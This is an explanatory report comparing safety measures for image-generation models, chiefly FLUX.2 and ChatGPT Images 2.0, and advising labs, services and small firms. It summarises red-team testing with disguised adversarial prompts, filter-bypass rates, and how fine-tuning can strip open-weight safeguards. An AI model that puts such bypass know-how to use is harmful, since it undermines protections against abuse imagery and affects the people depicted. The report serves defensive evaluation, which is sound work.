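Black Forest Labs used safeguards at every stage for FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models, the large [dev] and four smaller [klein] models. The company filtered the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the models to suppress NCII and CSAM both in pictures generated from prompts and in edits of uploaded pictures. After release, it relies on filters, licences and requests to take down services that misuse the models.

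Black Forest Labs commissioned another company, Cinder, to test the models before each release with about 3,800 prompts, some of which included uploaded images. Some prompts asked for forbidden content directly, while others disguised the request or tried to combine features that are harmless individually. Human labellers judged the generated images and noted how a model had avoided an unsafe result, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image. Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine its fine-tuning.

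Black Forest Labs reports that its later training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development). The company also reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 was the weakest model tested.

The human labels and the comparison with competitors make this evaluation unusually informative. But Black Forest Labs chose what Cinder would test and published the results itself. The company reports failure rates only relative to Hunyuan Image 3.0, so outsiders cannot tell how often any of the models fails. If an early checkpoint failed on 30 per cent of prompts, for example, a 77 per cent reduction would leave a failure rate of 6.9 per cent, and a 98 per cent reduction would leave 0.6 per cent.

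The companies' results are also not fully comparable, because models that can only generate or only edit pictures took only that part of the test. Black Forest Labs had filtered the data before pre-training, so the 77 to 98 per cent does not measure how much the data filter contributed. The company says standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, but it gives no figures.

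Black Forest Labs concedes that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning, which is the biggest gap. The company expects removing its safeguards to take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. It also counts on platforms such as Hugging Face and CivitAI to remove adapted versions made for abuse. The first expectation is doubtful without a test, because many erased concepts came back in other models after fine-tuning on harmless pictures.

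The licences protect some of the models better than others. Black Forest Labs released [dev] and the two larger [klein] models under a non-commercial licence, and anyone who uses [dev] must run filters or review pictures by hand. The two smallest models have a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which has no such condition. The company expects the [klein] models to be the most popular for running on people's own computers, but they had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's test. Even for [dev], random checks can reach only a small share of users, since the Black Forest Labs model page counted 223,253 downloads in one month.

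Black Forest Labs reveals much less about its training data than about its safeguards. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. Stability AI disclosed even less about SDXL's data, since it did not say how it had filtered it. A firm that adopts SDXL therefore has to test the model to find out whether its training made it safer.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0, a closed service

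OpenAI relies far more on checks outside the image model, which screen requests, uploaded pictures and finished images. These checks work with any kind of image model, which is useful to OpenAI because not all its image models use diffusion. The model described in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that 27 of the 685 pictures that violated the company's policy got past both its prompt filter and its image filter. Without the prompt filter, 87 would have got through, and without the image filter, 156. In the model's "thinking" mode, the prompt filter caught 48 per cent of the violating pictures and the image filter caught 77 per cent. A service that can run only one filter should therefore check finished images, although a prompt filter avoids generating pictures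 that the service would then block.

OpenAI also acts against users who repeatedly attempt misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of biological misuse, and the company suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. In November 2026 it announced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abuse material. The company also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America, and it can close accounts or report users to the authorities for repeated violations.

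OpenAI publishes failure rates for its safeguards, but it tested its own system and used an automatic grader. Cinder's evaluation for Black Forest Labs used human labels and included competing models, but Black Forest Labs did not publish the failure rates. Readers cannot tell from the two reports which company's safeguards work better.

### Should data curation come first?

Some researchers want developers to prioritise the training data. Creţu and colleagues quote earlier work that calls filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities and a natural first step towards safety. Filtering the data affects every copy of the model and leaves users no separate filter to switch off. Friedrich and colleagues, whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, found no measurable loss of image quality when they removed the 1.2 per cent of pictures that their classifier flagged.

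Others would spend the money on post-training and moderation. Creţu and colleagues' results support this choice, though they do not argue for it directly. They conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Their filter was also blunt, removing more than a quarter of each dataset. Correcting a filtering mistake requires more training. If the model's weights are open, a user can also undo much of the filter's protection in under an hour.

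Filtering the training data affects every copy of the model. This is a good reason to prefer it to an external filter, but not to a weight edit, which also reaches every user. Neither data filtering nor weight editing reliably survives fine-tuning, which removed most of data filtering's advantage in Friedrich and colleagues' study and almost completely reversed some weight edits.

Post-training has the larger measured effect, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Friedrich and colleagues' filter reduced unsafe outputs for adversarial prompts by about a fifth, whereas Black Forest Labs reports a reduction of at least 77 per cent from safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may also have worked better because the models had already trained on filtered data. Testing this would require applying the same fine-tuning to one model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered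 data, then comparing the results.

The law requires developers to remove illegal material, so they do not need to wait for that experiment to do it. A moderate filter for explicit sexual content is also worth using if a company is going to train a model anyway. Stricter filters are harder to justify because they delete many more harmless pictures, and the money could instead pay for safety fine-tuning and tests.

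### A lab about to train an open-weight model

This lab can still use every safeguard. It should first search its data for illegal images, using hash lists for known material and classifiers for new material, and report what it finds. It then has to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set, as Thorn recommends for open models. Removing the sexual content is usually better, because detectors recognise it more reliably than they estimate age, and most customers would miss it less than they would miss pictures of children.

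The lab can compare filters on small models before the main training run. Friedrich and colleagues used about 2,581 GPU-hours for 21 training runs, an average of 123 GPU-hours, or about $355, per run at the price in the table. The lab should repeat each run several times, because chance alone can shift the results by a few points. It should also test different text encoders, since switching from CLIP to Safe-CLIP reduced unsafe pictures more than filtering did.

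After pre-training, the lab should fine-tune the model to suppress any remaining unsafe content, and retest it after each later stage. It should also fine-tune a copy on harmless pictures and test that copy, which would partly fill the gap in Cinder's evaluation. The lab should provide a licence and filters because they help with users who want to follow the rules, but it cannot count on either to stop anyone else.

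The main remaining risk is that someone deliberately retrains the model. Developers often make this easier because customers also want to adapt models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) includes a base version built for fine-tuning, and a compressed version runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. The lab must decide before release whether it can accept this risk, since it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

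### A company hosting a closed service

A company that trains its own model can use all the same methods, but it still has to remove illegal material from its training data. For everything else, it should start with filters on prompts, uploads and finished images, which it can update the same day.

Account limits make the filters much more effective. In the test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, about 0.87 per cent of attempts produced an unsafe picture that got past both filters. If attempts are independent, a user would need 344 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The filters would catch an unsafe picture in about 21 per cent of those attempts, so if the service paused the account for a day after each catch, the 344 attempts would take more than two months. Someone could get around this with new accounts, so the service also has to make those harder to open.

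Filters take time, which matters most for live services. Runway, which makes AI video, designed a system that scans frames while the user watches and stops the stream if it finds a problem. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) reports that this takes less than half a second. A similar check would add at most a sixth to the wait for an image that takes three seconds to generate, such as one from FLUX 3.1.

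The company should then make the model itself safer, so that safety does not depend on the filters alone. If OpenAI's filters for sexual content failed or someone stole the weights, very little would prevent a user from generating explicit images. Safety fine-tuning and guidance would both reduce the dependence on filters.

Some unsafe images will still get past the filters. If one in a million of the 4 billion images people create with OpenAI's products each week were unsafe and undetected, that would be 4,000 a week. The filters will also block some harmless requests, and a company should measure how many, because customers who are refused too often may switch to a less careful service.

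### A small firm using someone else's weights

A small firm first has to choose a model. It should prefer one with published safety tests and check what the licence requires. FLUX.2 [dev] comes with a filter requirement, but its standard licence is non-commercial. The smallest [klein] models are free for commercial use, and the Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* model card states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence, so a firm using that model has to decide for itself whether to run filters.

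A small firm should add safeguards beyond the model itself before opening its service to customers. Even NVIDIA pairs *flux.2-klein-4b* with its own Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail, according to its page for the model. A firm with little money can use Coop, ROOST's free review and reporting tool, which also combines hash-list matching with classifiers from Google and OpenAI. The firm should apply early for access to OpenAI's classifier.

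Firms can also leave out features that their customers do not need. Disabling photo uploads, for example, prevents users from asking the model to undress a person in a picture. Weight edits and guidance are useful for narrower problems, such as keeping a brand's mascot out of violent images.

Many small firms fine-tune the model on their own products or style, and the original developer's safety tests then no longer apply. Friedrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on safe pictures can make a model less safe. The firm should therefore run the same set of lawful adversarial prompts before and after its own training. It still cannot find out what the original data contained. If someone later finds illegal images in that data, the firm will have to rely on the developer to say which models are affected, and may need to replace its model.

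### A developer told to block a new character

Suppose a film studio asks a developer to stop its released model from drawing a character. On a closed service, the developer can block the character's name within hours. The block will miss prompts that describe the character without naming it, so the developer also needs a filter for finished images, which can compare each image with reference pictures of the character. The classifiers in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* take a written policy as input, so they can apply a new rule to prompts immediately, but they handle only text and cannot recognise the character in a picture.

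Next, the developer can edit the weights. A closed-form edit takes seconds, but the developer has to list similar characters that the model should still draw, then test the edited model on those characters and on indirect descriptions of the blocked one. If it passes, it can replace the old model within days. Retraining without the character would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and might not even work, as Mickey Mouse's appearance in CommonCanvas shows.

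Editing a model's weights to remove a character may be pointless if the character is newer than the training data. The model probably cannot draw the character from its name, but a user can upload a picture of it. Black Forest Labs, for instance, lets users of FLUX 3 Image Klein supply up to ten reference pictures. When the character comes from the user's pictures rather than the weights, the developer needs filters for uploads and finished images.

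With an open-weight model, the developer can edit the model to remove a character, publish the new version, and add the character to the filters in its code repository. It can also ask hosting platforms to switch to the new version and send takedown requests to websites that sell pictures of the character. People who downloaded the old weights can keep using them. Many will eventually move to a better model, and the developer can leave the character out of that model's training data. This may take a while, though. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025 and FLUX 3 Image Klein eleven months later.

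If the studio also objects to the use of its pictures in training, filters and edits do not address the complaint. The developer would have to retrain the model without those pictures, withdraw it or agree on a licence with the studio.
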